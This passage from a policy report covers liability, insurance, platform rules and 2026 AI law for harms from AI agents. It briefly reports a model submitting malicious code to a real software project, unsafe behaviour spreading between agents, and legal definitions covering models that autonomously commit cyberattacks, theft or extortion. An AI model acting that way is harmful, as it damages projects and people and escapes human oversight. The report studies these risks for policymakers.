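Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore base the extra damages on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a developer pays them only if the best way to prevent the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Courts would find this link hard to judge. American law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and has no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so Weil expects legislatures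 would have to act.

Nobody can sue over a near miss, because a lawsuit requires an injury. In July 2026, Anthropic's model submitted malicious code to a real software project, but the British testers found no real-world harm. Weil wants developers to pay for incidents that give this kind of warning, but the project's maintainer would have had little to claim.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can hold a developer liable for the decision to release a model. Weil compares it to driving, where a court considers whether the driver was speeding, not whether the journey was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan cites a Pennsylvania case that held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could ask the same about a model. He adds that strict liability may stop useful releases, because developers pay for all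 the harm but capture only part of the benefit. If a model earns its developer $100, brings other people $200 and does $150 of harm, the developer would lose $50 under strict liability and withdraw the model, even though society gains $150 from its use.

### How insurance could correct the underinvestment

The effect of insurance depends on whose losses the policy covers and whether the insurer charges careful customers less. A company with full cover has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care.

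Kunreuther and Muermann (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, studied two neighbours who can each suffer a loss L directly or through the other. Each can lower the chance of a direct loss, p, and each buys full insurance at a price that reflects the risk. If γ′ is the cost of slightly more protection, the neighbours protect themselves until

γ′ = (1 − p)L, if each insures only against its own losses

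γ′ = (2 − p)L, if each also insures against the losses it passes to the other

The best level for both together is

γ′ = 2(1 − p)L

With ordinary insurance, each neighbour counts only half of the benefit of taking care. At-fault insurance makes both neighbours slightly too careful, because each pays for its own direct loss even when the other's accident would have destroyed the same property anyway.

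Suppose two companies have agents that work together, and each company has $1 million at stake. Each starts with a 20 percent chance of a direct breach, and reducing that chance by x costs $8.5 million × x². A breach at one always spreads to the other.

| | Chance of direct breach | Spending on protection | Average total cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20% | $0 | $360,000 |
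| Insurance for own losses | 15% | $21,000 | $299,000 |
| At-fault insurance | 8.8% | $108,000 | $274,900 |
| Best for both | 9.3% | $97,000 | $274,700 |

At-fault insurance achieves almost all of the improvement here. Kunreuther and Muermann find that it can do worse than ordinary insurance where protection is so expensive that little of it is worth buying. At-fault insurance also requires the insurer to see what precautions each customer takes and to establish whose accident came first. Fire insurers generally pay for their own customers' losses regardless of who caused them, partly because it is so hard to establish who did. One old New York ruling made whoever carelessly started a fire liable to the owner of the first building, but not to the owners of the buildings it spread to.

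A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears, can also encourage protection. Kunreuther and Muermann show that a compulsory deductible helps only if losses are fairly rare and the cost of protection does not rise too quickly. By their formula, it would not help the two companies above. With costs rising as steeply as theirs, it would help only if the chance of a direct breach under full insurance were below about 3 percent. A regulator would have to enforce the deductible, because otherwise a competing insurer could attract customers by offering full cover.

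Some insurers have gone further and required precautions. In nineteenth-century New England, factory owners formed mutual insurance companies that inspected each mill and cancelled the policies of careless members. One insured only factories with automatic sprinklers. Kunreuther and Muermann also cite research on Swiss buildings insurance, where local state monopolies charged 70 percent less than competing private companies, spent more on fire prevention and had less damage. A monopoly insures the neighbouring buildings too, so it also benefits when prevention stops a fire from spreading.

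### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers have less information about AI risks than they had about fire risks. Schwarcz and Wolff compare AI insurance to cyber insurance, which did little to reduce companies' risks. Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Attackers also changed their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

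Insurers mostly judged a company's security by a questionnaire and set its premium by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case the record came up in court. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable. It credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard, though they could have done that and still had a poor record overall.

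Shared models also make insurance harder because many companies can suffer losses at once. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million loss, an insurer can expect about $10 million in claims a year and will almost never face more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 billion bill.

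In 2025, insurers were moving away from covering AI, according to Tech Policy Press. New companies saw a business opportunity. An article from the Institute for Law & AI lists start-ups that price AI risks or offer dedicated cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the article's author works. The article leaves open whether the new market will reduce harm or mostly shield customers from lawsuits.

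Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where customers put little pressure on developers and optimistic founders may ignore the danger. He would require the few largest developers to insure against these catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects none of this to happen without government intervention, so even this private remedy would depend on a public rule.

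More liability would not necessarily benefit victims either. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many victims already have health or other insurance. Strict liability would make customers pay again, through higher prices, for cover they already have. This argument is stronger for injuries to people than for a breach at a company with no insurance against it.

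### Platform rules and agents that bargain

An organisation can set rules for its own agents without a court or an insurer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* divides deployments by how far these rules reach. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated system, several organisations send agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole system. An open environment, such as the public internet, has no central authority. As its agents move into more open environments, a deployer can apply fewer of the necessary controls itself.

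A platform owner can govern a federated system. For example, the operator of a travel marketplace could admit only agents with a verified owner, require them to run in isolated environments and limit how many agents read each message. Like shop owners during the epidemic, it has a reason to act because members leave a dangerous marketplace. But suppose a breach that is otherwise certain would cost members $1 million and outsiders $2 million. A rule that prevents the breach for $1.5 million would avoid $3 million in losses, but the operator will not adopt it, even if it cares about every dollar its members lose.

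In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes including the outsiders in the deal. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He argues that capable agents would let people bargain in the way Coase described with very little time or expense. A parent whose child has asthma could have an agent that charges diesel trucks to enter her street. Each truck's agent would compare the charge with the cost of another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could join together almost instantly to negotiate with a factory.

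Agents could collect the last $80,000 for the hotel group's $500,000 training from the travel firms, but only if the firms knew in advance that a breach at the hotel group might reach them.

The largest group such bargains leave out is people who don't know they are exposed, such as the customers of a company three steps along a chain of infected agents. Nobody can identify those customers until the breach has happened. People without a capable agent are also left out, and those with little money may sell their protection cheaply. Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, and accepts that a democratic process must decide who starts with which rights and that courts must enforce the deals. Bargaining can't stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, and he leaves catastrophic risks of that kind to the state.

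More bargaining would also mean more contact between agents. If each message from a negotiating agent reaches 1,000 others, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of copying unsafe behaviour and passing it on, R is 2. A market designed to settle externalities could then spread unsafe behaviour, unless its operator restricted what agents accept from unfamiliar agents.

### What the law requires in December 2026

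The European Union has the most demanding law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that breach these duties can face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

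The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act mainly delayed other parts of it. Most duties for "high-risk" uses now begin on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The EU's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models kept their original start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay provided more time but did not fix the Act.

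The delay matters for agents because the high-risk rules are the ones that apply to many deployers. Mills notes that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies another company's system or uses it for a high-risk purpose. The EU also dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive meant to help people harmed by AI get compensation, so they must rely on national law and the general rules on defective products.

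California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Ramakrishnan notes that the risks covered include a model that carries out a cyberattack, theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, which fits the agent incidents of 2026 well. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that penalties are capped at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That is far too little to reflect the harm. They still prefer disclosure to stricter liability, because incident reports would give regulators and insurers the data that cyber insurance lacked for two decades.

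New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main duties take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Ramakrishnan, its definition of critical harm also covers autonomous conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it.

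The federal government has relied on companies' promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors a month before the standards are due.

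| Measure | Prices harm? | Sets a safety standard? | Requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes, mainly to regulators |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developers must follow their own published plans | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Developers must have a safety plan | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | Voluntary, with minimum standards due in January 2027 | Voluntary outside audits |
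| American negligence law | Yes, after the harm | Reasonable care, as judged by a court | Only through lawsuits |

Only negligence law makes a company pay according to the damage it does, and it applies only when a victim can find the company and prove its fault. The four newer measures mostly concern the developers of the largest models. A deployer that gives an ordinary model access to its payroll system and lets it read messages from strangers falls outside all four, unless its use counts as high-risk in Europe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sets out for policymakers who could act on each danger that arises between organisations, and for some it finds no existing body in a position to act.
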